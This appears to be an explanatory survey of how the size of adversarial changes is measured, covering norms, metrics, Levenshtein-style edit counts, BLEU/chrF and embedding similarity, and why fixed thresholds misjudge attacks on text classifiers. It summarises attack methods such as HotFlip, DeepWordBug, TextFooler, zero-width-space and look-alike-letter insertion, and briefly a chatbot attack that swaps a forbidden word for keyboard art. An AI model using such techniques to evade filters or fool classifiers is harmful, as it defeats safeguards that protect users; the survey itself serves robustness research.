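# Measuring the size of adversarial changes without norms, and why a fixed distance threshold can fail

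## What counts as a small change to an input

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are images. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes an attacker adding a small, carefully calculated pattern to an image of a panda, after which a model classifies the result as a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers fooled the simple models inside spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial changes.

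Most of this work defines an adversarial example as an altered input whose distance from the original is below a fixed threshold. For images, that distance is usually the length of the vector of pixel changes. Sentences and computer programs are not vectors, so researchers studying attacks on them have to choose another measure, and it is an open question whether a small distance on that measure corresponds to a harmless change.

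### The broad definition and the bounded one

A classifier f is a model that assigns each input x a label f(x) from a fixed set of categories. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the correct label, or true label, as the verdict of a labelling oracle O. The oracle is an ideal judge who returns the right label O(x) for any input, or a "garbage" verdict where no label fits, as with a smudge among handwritten digits. In experiments, the majority judgement of human viewers usually approximates the oracle. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) notes that people may be the best available approximation to the truth in tasks like recognising objects, but that they also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions.

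Goodfellow and Papernot define an adversarial example broadly, as an input x' that an attacker has designed to make the model's output f(x') differ from the correct output O(x'). This definition doesn't mention distance or require an original input. Goodfellow gives the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting chosen to confuse a vision model. The model returned only the tag "material".

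The bounded definition is narrower. Take an input x that the classifier gets right, a measure of distance d, and a threshold ε (epsilon). An adversarial example is then any x' such that

d(x, x') ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x).

Researchers adopted this version because the broad one is so hard to apply. Checking whether f(x') ≠ O(x') requires knowing O(x'), but an attack program generates candidates that nobody has labelled, and asking people about each one is slow and expensive. Goodfellow describes the solution as propagating labels. The test set already contains x with its true label, so if x' is close enough to x, the evaluator gives x' the same label. The threshold is meant to ensure that the copied label is correct. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the threshold must make the change invisible. On this account, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, since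 a larger ε tests the model on more of the possible inputs.

The bounded definition therefore assumes that no change within the threshold alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues write this as O(x') = O(x) whenever d(x, x') ≤ ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use the same assumption to motivate the definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A computer can check the distance and the prediction, but it cannot check the assumption, because that would require labels that nobody has collected. For some measures and thresholds, the assumption is false.

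### Norms, metrics and looser measures

For images, d is nearly always one of three distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out for an image stored as a list of n pixel intensities between 0 and 1. Let v = x' − x be the list of differences, pixel by pixel. The general formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary Euclidean length, called the L2 norm. As p grows without limit, the largest single difference dominates, and the result is the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm, max |vᵢ|. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.

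Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm, as a four-pixel image shows. Let x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). One attacker changes two pixels and produces (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4), with differences (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Another shifts every pixel up or down by 0.25 and produces (0.45, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65). The L2 distance is 0.5 in both cases. The L0 distances are 2 and 4, which makes the first change smaller, but the L∞ distances are 0.4 and 0.25, which makes the second smaller. A threshold set for one norm also can't be reused for another, because the same change can have very different sizes. A shift of 0.1 in each of the 784 pixels of a standard handwritten-digit image has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner add that no distance of this kind perfectly measures what people see as similar, and there is now a good deal of evidence on this point.

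A norm measures the length of a vector, so it presupposes inputs that one can add, subtract and multiply by a number. It must be zero only for the zero vector, it must double when the vector doubles, and the length of a sum must not exceed the sum of the lengths. (L0 breaks the doubling rule, since twice a change touches the same number of pixels. People call it a norm by courtesy.)

A metric asks for less. It is a function d on pairs of items, of whatever sort, that satisfies these conditions:

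- d(x, y) = 0 only if x and y are identical;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

Every norm yields a metric through d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖, and so does L0, although it is not a norm. But some metrics don't come from a norm. For example, Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, is a metric on strings of letters, which can't have a norm because they can't be multiplied by numbers.

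A dissimilarity measure is any function that scores how different two inputs are, and it may lack any of the properties of a metric. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) mentions a definition of robustness based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is not symmetric. The divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is about 0.51, but in the other direction it is about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.4, whether the change is small depends on which coin came first. The triangle inequality can also fail. A common way to compare meanings is to score two vectors by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Two successive turns of 45 degrees in the same direction score about 0.29 each, but the full turn of 90 degrees scores 1, which is more than their sum.

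Suppose that d is a metric and that every input within distance 5 of x has the same true label as x. If x' is at distance 2 from x, then by the triangle inequality every input within distance 3 of x' also has that label. If d does not satisfy the triangle inequality, we cannot draw this conclusion about the inputs near x', and a series of steps that are each within the threshold can end at any distance from x.

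### Why text has no natural norm

A norm measures distance by subtracting one input from another, and words can't be subtracted. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) contrasts text with images on this point. Pixel intensities are continuous, so the distance between two images is easy to compute, and an attacker can follow gradients (the directions in which a tiny adjustment raises the model's error fastest) to a nearby image. Because words are discrete, it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two of them, and no arbitrarily small adjustment to "good" produces another word.

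Norms can be applied to text by giving each character a number, as computers already do. In the standard encoding, b is 98, c is 99 and r is 114, so "cat" is 1 away from "bat" and 15 away from "rat", but these distances reflect only the order of the alphabet. Changes in length make the problem worse. Adding one letter to "now" gives "know", yet a comparison position by position finds a mismatch at every place because the added letter shifts the others. Another way is to replace each word with an embedding, a vector assigned by a trained model, and apply a norm to the vectors. But an attacker who slightly changes an embedding usually gets a vector that matches no word, and then has to use the nearest actual word, which may not be close.

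Text also rarely allows the invisible changes that made the image results so striking. Carlini and Wagner could make a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page from the documentation of an open-source library for attacking language models, states that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are identical. Computer character sets do include invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that look alike, but if a change uses only ordinary visible characters, a reader who compares the two versions can always find it.

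TextAttack sorts attacks on text by what their designers counted as a small change. Some attacks keep the altered text visually similar to the original by changing only a few characters, as a typing error would. Others keep it semantically similar by paraphrasing. A change can be small by one standard and large by the other. Vassilev and colleagues discuss an attack on chatbots that replaces a forbidden word with a drawing of the word made out of keyboard characters. They put the semantic distance between the two prompts at exactly zero, but any count of changed characters would be large. Conversely, inserting "not" adds only four characters to a sentence, including a space, and can reverse its meaning.

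### When an attack has succeeded

The bounded definition above compares the new prediction with the old one. Not everyone does. Carlini and colleagues remark that some authors require the classifier to be wrong about x', while others accept any x' whose predicted label differs from that of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the possibilities by the label against which an author compares f(x'):

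- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x);
- error region: f(x') ≠ O(x'), so the model is wrong about the new input's own label;
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ O(x), so the prediction differs from the original input's true label.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region version "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball". The ball is the set of inputs within the threshold distance of the original input.

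Take a film review, "The film was good", whose true label is positive, and suppose that each change below falls within the threshold.

| Changed review (true label) | Prediction before → after | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was great" (positive) | positive → negative | yes | yes | yes |
| "The film was not good" (negative) | positive → negative | yes | no | yes |
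| "The film was not good" (negative) | positive → positive | no | yes | no |
| "The film was great" (positive) | negative → negative | no | yes | yes |
| "The film was great" (positive) | negative → positive | yes | no | no |

Two of the definitions misjudge the two rows with "not good" and a correct start. They record a successful attack when the model correctly changes its answer in response to the "not", and no attack when it overlooks the "not" and gets the answer wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind of input an invariance adversarial example. In the more familiar sensitivity adversarial example, a harmless change flips the prediction.

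Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions that together make the three definitions agree. If the classifier is right about x, then f(x) = O(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance become the same test. If the change preserves the true label, then O(x') = O(x), and corrupted instance and error region become the same test. The first condition is easy to arrange; TextAttack, for one, skips any input that the model already gets wrong. The second is the assumption behind the bounded definition. Working with images, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions hold approximately for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. That seems fair for faint noise on a photograph, but applying it to sentences means assuming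 that a small change preserves the true label, which is what is in doubt.

When the second condition fails, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk can differ widely. Gourdeau and colleagues consider parity, a rule that labels a string of bits by whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. With a threshold of one bit, a classifier that follows the rule perfectly therefore fails the corrupted-instance test on every input, even though its error-region risk is zero.

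Diochnos and colleagues analyze a case in which the true rule outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1, and the model has learned a rule of the same form with a different list. Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the model's list has 20. By their formulas, it takes an average of about 10 flips to change the model's prediction on a random input, but an average of no more than 3 to reach an input that the model gets wrong. About half of the model's 20 bits are 0 in a random input, and an attacker has to flip all of those before the model outputs "yes". The correct answer becomes "yes" once the attacker flips whichever of the 2 bits on the true list are 0, and the model usually still outputs "no". Measuring robustness by changes of prediction therefore overstates it more than threefold in this case.

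Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, as do Gourdeau and colleagues, but it again requires an oracle, because the evaluator has to know the true label of x'. The corrupted-instance test needs only the label of x, which is already in the data set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes this test as the most widely used in the literature. It also mentions a stricter rule, under which a change is adversarial only if the prediction flips while the true label stays the same. In studies of text, a "valid" adversarial example usually means something like this.

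### Three uses of a threshold

The inequality d(x, x') ≤ ε serves different purposes in different studies, and a value of ε that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

A distance threshold can define what an attacker is allowed to do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model that sets such limits, since otherwise nobody could test its claims. An attacker without limits could replace the picture outright or tamper with the model itself. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in the L2 norm, an attack has to stay within 1.5 to refute the claim. An attack that is small in the L∞ norm instead may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim. Real attackers don't have to stay within these limits. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images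 the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Malware writers care whether the altered program still works, however many bytes have changed.

The threshold can also be used to score a defence. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) defines robust loss as the share of examples that the classifier either gets wrong or labels differently somewhere within radius r. Carlini and colleagues give a related score, the average over examples of the worst loss that any change within ε can cause. They also give one that needs no threshold, the average distance to the nearest successful change. Exact values usually can't be computed, because finding the worst change means searching the whole ball. Published scores from attacks are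 therefore estimates that a better attack may lower. The assumption that every input in the ball around x shares its true label matters more here than when the threshold only limits an attacker, because if it is false, a model loses points for correctly answering the inputs whose labels differ.

In work on text, the threshold most often serves as a filter. An attack program proposes many altered sentences and discards those that fail some test of closeness. Belinkov and Glass list limits on the number of edits and minimum scores for word or sentence similarity. An altered sentence counts as a success if it passes the filter and fools the model. TextAttack reports one run of DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, against a classifier of film reviews on 200 examples. The classifier got 43 wrong before any attack. The attack flipped 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5 per cent,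 which left the classifier with 14.5 per cent accuracy over the full 200. It altered 15.5 per cent of the words on average, or about three words in a typical 19-word review. The success rate does not measure whether those reviews still meant the same to a reader. A looser filter admits more candidates and can only raise the rate. Since the search keeps whatever changes the prediction, it will also keep changes that reverse the meaning if the filter lets them through.

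## Counting edits to a text

The simplest way to measure a change to a text is to count the edits that produce it. Counting needs no trained model or human judge, and many attacks on text limit the number of edits. The count depends on which operations are treated as one edit, and on whether an edit applies to a character, a token or a word.

### Hamming, Levenshtein and Damerau

Hamming distance counts the positions where two strings differ. It allows only substitutions, so shifting letters inflates it. Moving the s in "stale" from the front to the back gives "tales", but the Hamming distance between them is 5 because they differ at every position.

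Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for error-correcting codes. The distance between "stale" and "tales" is 2, because deleting the s at the start of "stale" and adding one at the end gives "tales".

A program finds this number by working up from the beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of string s and the first j letters of string t. Reducing i letters to nothing takes i deletions, and building j letters from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. For all other entries,

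D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of s is the same as the j-th letter of t, and 1 if it is not. The first option deletes a letter of s, the second inserts a letter of t, and the third matches or substitutes. For "form" (rows) and "from" (columns), the table looks like this:

| | (empty) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
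| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The entry in row o and column r is the distance between "fo" and "fr". The entries above it, to its left and diagonally above it are 1, 1 and 0. Because the letters differ, the new entry is the smallest of these plus 1, which is 1. The bottom right corner gives the distance between the full words, which is 2.

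Swapping two neighbouring letters is a common typing error, and counting it as two edits may seem too many. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts such a swap as one edit. It adds a fourth option, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, wherever the last two letters of one string are those of the other in reverse order. In the table, this lowers the entry for "for" and "fro" from 2 to 1, and the final distance also becomes 1. This simple extension never edits a swapped pair again, so it can violate the triangle inequality. It puts "no" at distance 1 from "on", and "on" at distance 1 from "own", but "no" at distance 3 from "own". Fixing this requires a slower algorithm.

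*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that plain Levenshtein distance satisfies all the conditions for a metric. It is symmetric because a single edit can undo any other. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the edits that turn x into y, followed by those that turn y into z, also turn x into z. The distance can be computed exactly and quickly. Comparing two texts of 1,000 characters takes a table of about a million entries, which a computer fills in a fraction of a second.

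### Characters, tokens and words

The recurrence works for any sequence of symbols, including the tokens (words or fragments of words) that language models read. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness in Both Domains* that attacks on characters and attacks on tokens both keep a Levenshtein distance small, counted in characters for the first and in tokens for the second.

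The choice of unit can change how two edits compare. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five character edits, while replacing "good" with "bad" takes only three, even though it reverses a review. Counted in words, both changes have size 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey of attacks on text, criticize word counts because texts with the same number of altered words can either stay close to the original or contradict it.

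The unit also affects which attack seems to change the text least. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks against the language model BERT on short news items from the AG's News collection. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, changed an average of 53 characters per item. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed about 12, and their own attack, Charmer, changed 3.7. A limit of 20 characters would exclude the average TextFooler result but allow the average results of the other two. A limit on words would count one misspelled letter the same as a whole new word, and much of TextFooler's disadvantage would disappear.

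### Dividing by length

Three changed words matter more in a headline than in a novel, so many studies divide the number of edits by the length of the text. The result is the perturbation rate, usually the percentage of words changed.

Take a ten-word review, "The acting was good and I really enjoyed this film", and change "good" to "bad" and "enjoyed" to "hated". Two words out of ten have changed, a rate of 20 per cent, and the verdict is now the opposite. In a 200-word review, the same two replacements give a rate of 1 per cent, and the remaining 198 words may still make the original opinion plain. But a limit of 10 per cent, which allows only one change in the short review, allows 20 in the long one. That could be enough to replace every word that expresses an opinion. Counts and rates can also disagree about which of two texts is closer to its original:

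| Change | Words changed | Rate | Within 5 words? | Within 10 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words in a 10-word review | 2 | 20% | yes | no |
| 10 words in a 200-word review | 10 | 5% | no | yes |

Dividing Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer text also stops it from being a metric. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) does this division, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. The words "no" and "non" are one edit apart, as are "non" and "on", so each pair has a divided distance of 1/3. But "no" and "on" are two edits apart and two letters long, so their divided distance is 1, more than the other two combined. Limiting the divided distance of each small step therefore doesn't guarantee that the overall distance stays within the sum of those limits.

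### Edit counts as a budget

An edit budget lets an attacker change a text in any way that stays within a set number or rate of edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, set the budget at 10 per cent of the characters. Their attack uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-character change would raise its error most, and searches for several changes that work well together. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto made a classifier move the item from world news to science and technology. On average, the attack needed to change 4.18 per cent of the characters. Crowd workers' median accuracy in sorting the items fell only from 87.49 per cent on clean items to 85.71 per cent on altered ones, so the edits seldom hid the topic. The budget alone does not explain this result, because HotFlip also rejected any edit that produced another word in the model's vocabulary.

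*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack with a fixed limit on the number of edits. It scores each word by how much it contributes to the model's prediction, then misspells the highest-scoring words one by one until it reaches the limit, which was 30 edits for every text in the main experiments. Many models of that time replaced any word outside their dictionary with the same "unknown" symbol, so 30 one-letter edits could erase 30 words from the model's input.

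Gao and colleagues calculate that their limit of 30 edits, at one edit per word, could change 16 per cent of the words in spam emails averaging 190 words. Items in AG's News average only 41 words, so the same limit could change nearly three quarters of the words, which makes the drop in accuracy on those items from 90.5 to 24.8 per cent less surprising. Gao and colleagues also counted swapping two letters as two edits. Swapping did worse than inserting, deleting or substituting a letter because the limit allowed only half as many misspelled words. The Damerau variant would remove this handicap by counting a swap of adjacent letters as one edit.

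More recent attacks often try to minimise the number of changes. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replace random words with synonyms until the model's prediction flips, then try other synonyms at the same places and restore original words where they can. They guide the search with a quality score that puts half its weight on reducing the perturbation rate and the rest on grammar, fluency and similarity of meaning. Against BERT, with a tight limit on queries to the model, the attack changed 12.41 per cent of the words in film reviews averaging 20 words, and 3.89 per cent in reviews averaging 215 words. That is about 2.5 words in a short review and 8.4 in a long one.

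Ten volunteers then judged whether altered reviews were positive or negative. Their answers matched the original label for 70.4 per cent of the short reviews and 90.6 per cent of the long ones, although the long reviews had more changed words. Those changes made up a smaller share of their words. The short reviews don't seem to have been much harder before they were altered, at least for a machine. The language model GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5 per cent of the unaltered short reviews and 93.3 per cent of the long ones. This is some evidence for dividing the number of changed words by the length of the text, though it comes from two sets of reviews and one kind of edit.

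A limit on the number of edits also doesn't specify which edits the attacker may make. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a defence that corrects typing errors before the text reaches the model. Such defences rely on attackers obeying certain rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word alone. An attack that followed all the rules succeeded in 0.96 per cent of cases, but dropping one rule could raise the figure to 98.09 per cent. Two studies with the same maximum number of edits may therefore be testing very different attackers.

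The number of possible texts grows so fast with the number of edits allowed that nobody can check them all. For a 100-character sentence and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, a formula in the same paper gives an upper bound of 5,628 strings within one edit and about 32 million within two. Charmer therefore makes the most damaging single edit it can find, keeps it, and looks for the next. The number of edits it reports is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a better search might find a closer one.

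### Invisible and glaring edits

A character count does not reflect what the characters look like. *WaveDetect* (2026), a study of how to recognise machine-written text, describes two attacks that exploit this. One replaces a Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. This counts as one edit, as does replacing "e" with "#", which any reader would notice. The other attack inserts zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, before and after every visible character. This adds 200 characters to a text of 100, a perturbation rate of 200 per cent, but leaves its appearance unchanged.

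These edits look small to a reader but can greatly change a model's input. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked versions of Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several named options. When they inserted a zero-width space after every character, one version got 72 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong. The damage increased with the growth in the number of tokens. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) likewise reports that look-alike letters and zero-width spaces change many of the language model Falcon's input tokens, even when the text looks similar.

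Converting both texts to a standard form before counting removes some of these differences. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that turn written instructions into robot movements, uses this method and applies one fixed limit on character edits to all its experiments. The standard form merges some variants of the same character but keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters apart, so replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike still counts as one edit. The study also requires an altered instruction to pass separate checks, including one for whether it still expresses the original task, which an edit limit could not have ensured.

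### Overlap scores from machine translation

Machine translation researchers developed scores that compare a program's output with a human translation, based on the pieces of text the two share. Three of these scores can also compare an altered sentence with its original.

BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the new text that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then combines these shares, with a penalty if the new text is too short. Because BLEU counts only exact matches, "The film was great" and "The film was awful" get the same score against "The film was good". METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts, also counting different forms of a word, synonyms and known paraphrases as matches, so it can give credit for "movie" in place of "film". It needs a list of synonyms for each language.

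The third score, chrF, compares sequences of characters. Suppose that a typing error turns "because" into "becuase". BLEU finds no matching word, but three of the six two-letter sequences (be, ec and se) survive. Precision P is the share of the new text's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the new text. Here both are 0.5. The usual version of chrF averages P and R over several sequence lengths and combines them as

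F = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight. Exchanging the two texts exchanges P and R and can change the score, so chrF does not yield a metric.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested how well these scores agree with human judgement. They changed one, two or three words in each of 900 French sentences, with the same number of sentences for each count. In a third of the sentences, the new words were whichever ones most disturbed a translation program. In another third, each new word had to be among the ten nearest neighbours of the old one in the program's embeddings. In the rest, the attack swapped letters inside words. Changing one word could turn "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", where the new word means "building", or into "Puorquoi faire cela ?".

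French speakers rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal, and both are well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

| French sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
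|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| One word replaced | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.486 |
| Two words replaced | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| Three words replaced | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.560 |
| Unrestricted new words | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| New words from nearest neighbours | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Letters swapped inside words | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

The rows with a fixed number of replaced words are the most informative about edit counts. Among sentences with exactly one replaced word, a word count gives every pair the same value, so it cannot explain any of the differences that readers saw. chrF explains some of them, but its correlation of 0.586 means that it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. It did worst on swapped letters, where comparing characters should help most.

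Michel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each a reference translation and the program's output. The correlations were 0.357 for BLEU, 0.478 for METEOR and 0.497 for chrF, and the difference between METEOR and chrF was not statistically significant. They also report that 90 per cent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 scored above 78 out of 100 on chrF. A filter set at 78 would therefore keep most of the harmless changes, but we cannot tell from this result how many harmful ones would also pass. Inserting "not" into a long sentence, for example, leaves nearly all its character sequences intact.

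An attack that changes more words can be less conspicuous. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new attack on a news classifier with an older one. The new attack changed 13.10 per cent of the words and the older one changed 6.66 per cent, but the paper describes the new attack's changes as typically more subtle. This judgement is based on a reading of examples, without ratings from independent readers.

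### Giving edits different costs

One repair is to give edits different weights. Each 1 in the Levenshtein recurrence can be replaced by a weight that depends on the letters involved, and the same table then yields the smallest total weight. Suppose that replacing "l" with the vertical bar "|" has weight 0.1 and every other edit has weight 1. Then "call" is at distance 0.2 from "ca||" and distance 2 from "cash", whereas the plain count puts both at 2. Weights could also be low for replacing a letter with one on a neighbouring key or one that sounds alike.

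For a weighted edit distance to remain a metric, each edit must have the same weight as its reverse, and no sequence of edits may have a lower total weight than the direct edit with the same result. If replacing "e" with "c" has a weight of 0.2, and replacing "c" with "o" also has a weight of 0.2, then replacing "e" with "o" may have a weight of at most 0.4.

Some attack rules amount to extreme weights. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention studies in which an attacker may replace a letter only with one nearby on the keyboard, which is like giving all other substitutions an infinite weight. Their own rule, which no table of letter weights can express, forbids edits that create a new English word. They were training CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, to give a caption nearly the same vector after a one-character change. Without the rule, the training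 also gives similar vectors to captions that name different things, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car". In one version of the model, training without the rule reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent, and training with it reduced accuracy less.

Assigning weights to letter changes cannot solve this problem, because the effect of a change depends on the word around it. Changing w to t turns "now" into "not", but it turns "flower" into "floter", which most readers would take for a typo. Weights for whole-word substitutions could do better, with a low weight for exchanging "film" and "movie" and a high one for "good" and "bad". But a vocabulary of 50,000 words contains more than a billion pairs, too many for people to weight by hand.

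## Scoring change of meaning with embeddings

A trained model can estimate how close two words or sentences are in meaning by the angle between their embeddings, so nobody has to weight the pairs by hand. Many word-replacement attacks use this estimate to decide which replacements count as small changes. The estimate is sometimes badly wrong, and an attack that tries thousands of replacements is likely to find some of these errors.

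### From text to accept or reject

A model first turns the original text and the altered text into vectors a and b. A program then calculates their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and accepts the change if the result reaches a threshold. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 accepts this change and a threshold of 0.98 rejects it. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

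Word embeddings such as GloVe come from statistics about which words occur near each other. "Good" and "bad" occur in much the same places, so their vectors can end up close together. Counter-fitting adjusts finished embeddings to address this, using a list of known synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler, the synonym attack mentioned above, picks candidate replacements for a word from its 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe.

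A sentence encoder gives one vector to a whole sentence or short passage. Attacks on text most often use the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE. Changing one word in a long text barely moves the vector, so many attacks encode only the 15 words centred on the change. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, collected the minimum similarities that well-known attacks require:

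| Attack | Where new words come from | Word similarity | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | synonyms in the WordNet database | none | none |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| TextFooler-Adj | counter-fitted embeddings | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| A2T | counter-fitted embeddings or BERT | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the position | none | 0.936 |
| CLARE | guesses of a smaller BERT-like model | none | 0.7 |

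TextFooler-Adj is a stricter version of TextFooler, with thresholds based on human ratings. A2T uses a different sentence encoder from the others, so its 0.9 threshold can't be compared with their scores.

An encoder can give high similarity scores to text that makes no sense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) uses BERT to compare versions of a spam email about a compromised account. A sensible rewording scored 0.992 against the original, but a string of meaningless letters still scored 0.735, so a threshold of 0.7 on this encoder would accept gibberish. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which "hit the delete key" scored 0.98 against "press the delete key" and "newspaper the delete key" scored 0.8. The paper converts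 similarity to a distance between 0 and 1, (1 − cos)/2, and divides the change in a model's explanation of its output by that distance, which gives a ratio much like adversarial gain. If the distance for a nonsensical edit is too small, the ratio is too large and the model looks more fragile than it is.

### Matching the words of two texts

BERTScore compares two texts token by token using contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about rivers or money. For each token in the new text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the original, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Matching each token in the original to the most similar token in the new text gives the recall R in the same way. The usual final score is 2PR/(P + R).

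Suppose that "good" and "bad" have a similarity of 0.8 in "The film was good" and "The film was bad", and that the other three words match perfectly. Then P and R are both (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4, so the score is 0.95. The same swap in a 20-word review would score 0.99. Averaging makes a reversed verdict lower the score less in a longer text, just as dividing an edit count by length makes the same edit count for less.

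Word Mover's Distance treats a text as a collection of words that share a total weight of 1. Moving weight from one word to another costs the amount moved times the distance between their embeddings, and the distance between the texts is the lowest total cost of turning one collection into the other. In symbols, it is the smallest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(i, j),

where c(i, j) is the distance between word i of the first text and word j of the second, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. The weights leaving each word must add up to its weight in the first text, and those arriving must add up to its weight in the second. If "good" is 0.6 from "bad", the swap costs 0.15 in a four-word review and 0.03 in a 20-word one.

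Word Mover's Distance satisfies the triangle inequality if the distances between words do. But it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance 0. Programs often delete very common words before calculating the distance, and lists of such words tend to include "not". Deleting "not" also puts a sentence and its negation at distance 0.

### Small turns that add up

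The score 1 − cos is not a metric. In the earlier example, the two 45-degree turns score 0.293 each, but the full 90-degree turn scores 1, which is more than their sum. The score also does not depend on vector length, so the different vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2) score 0.

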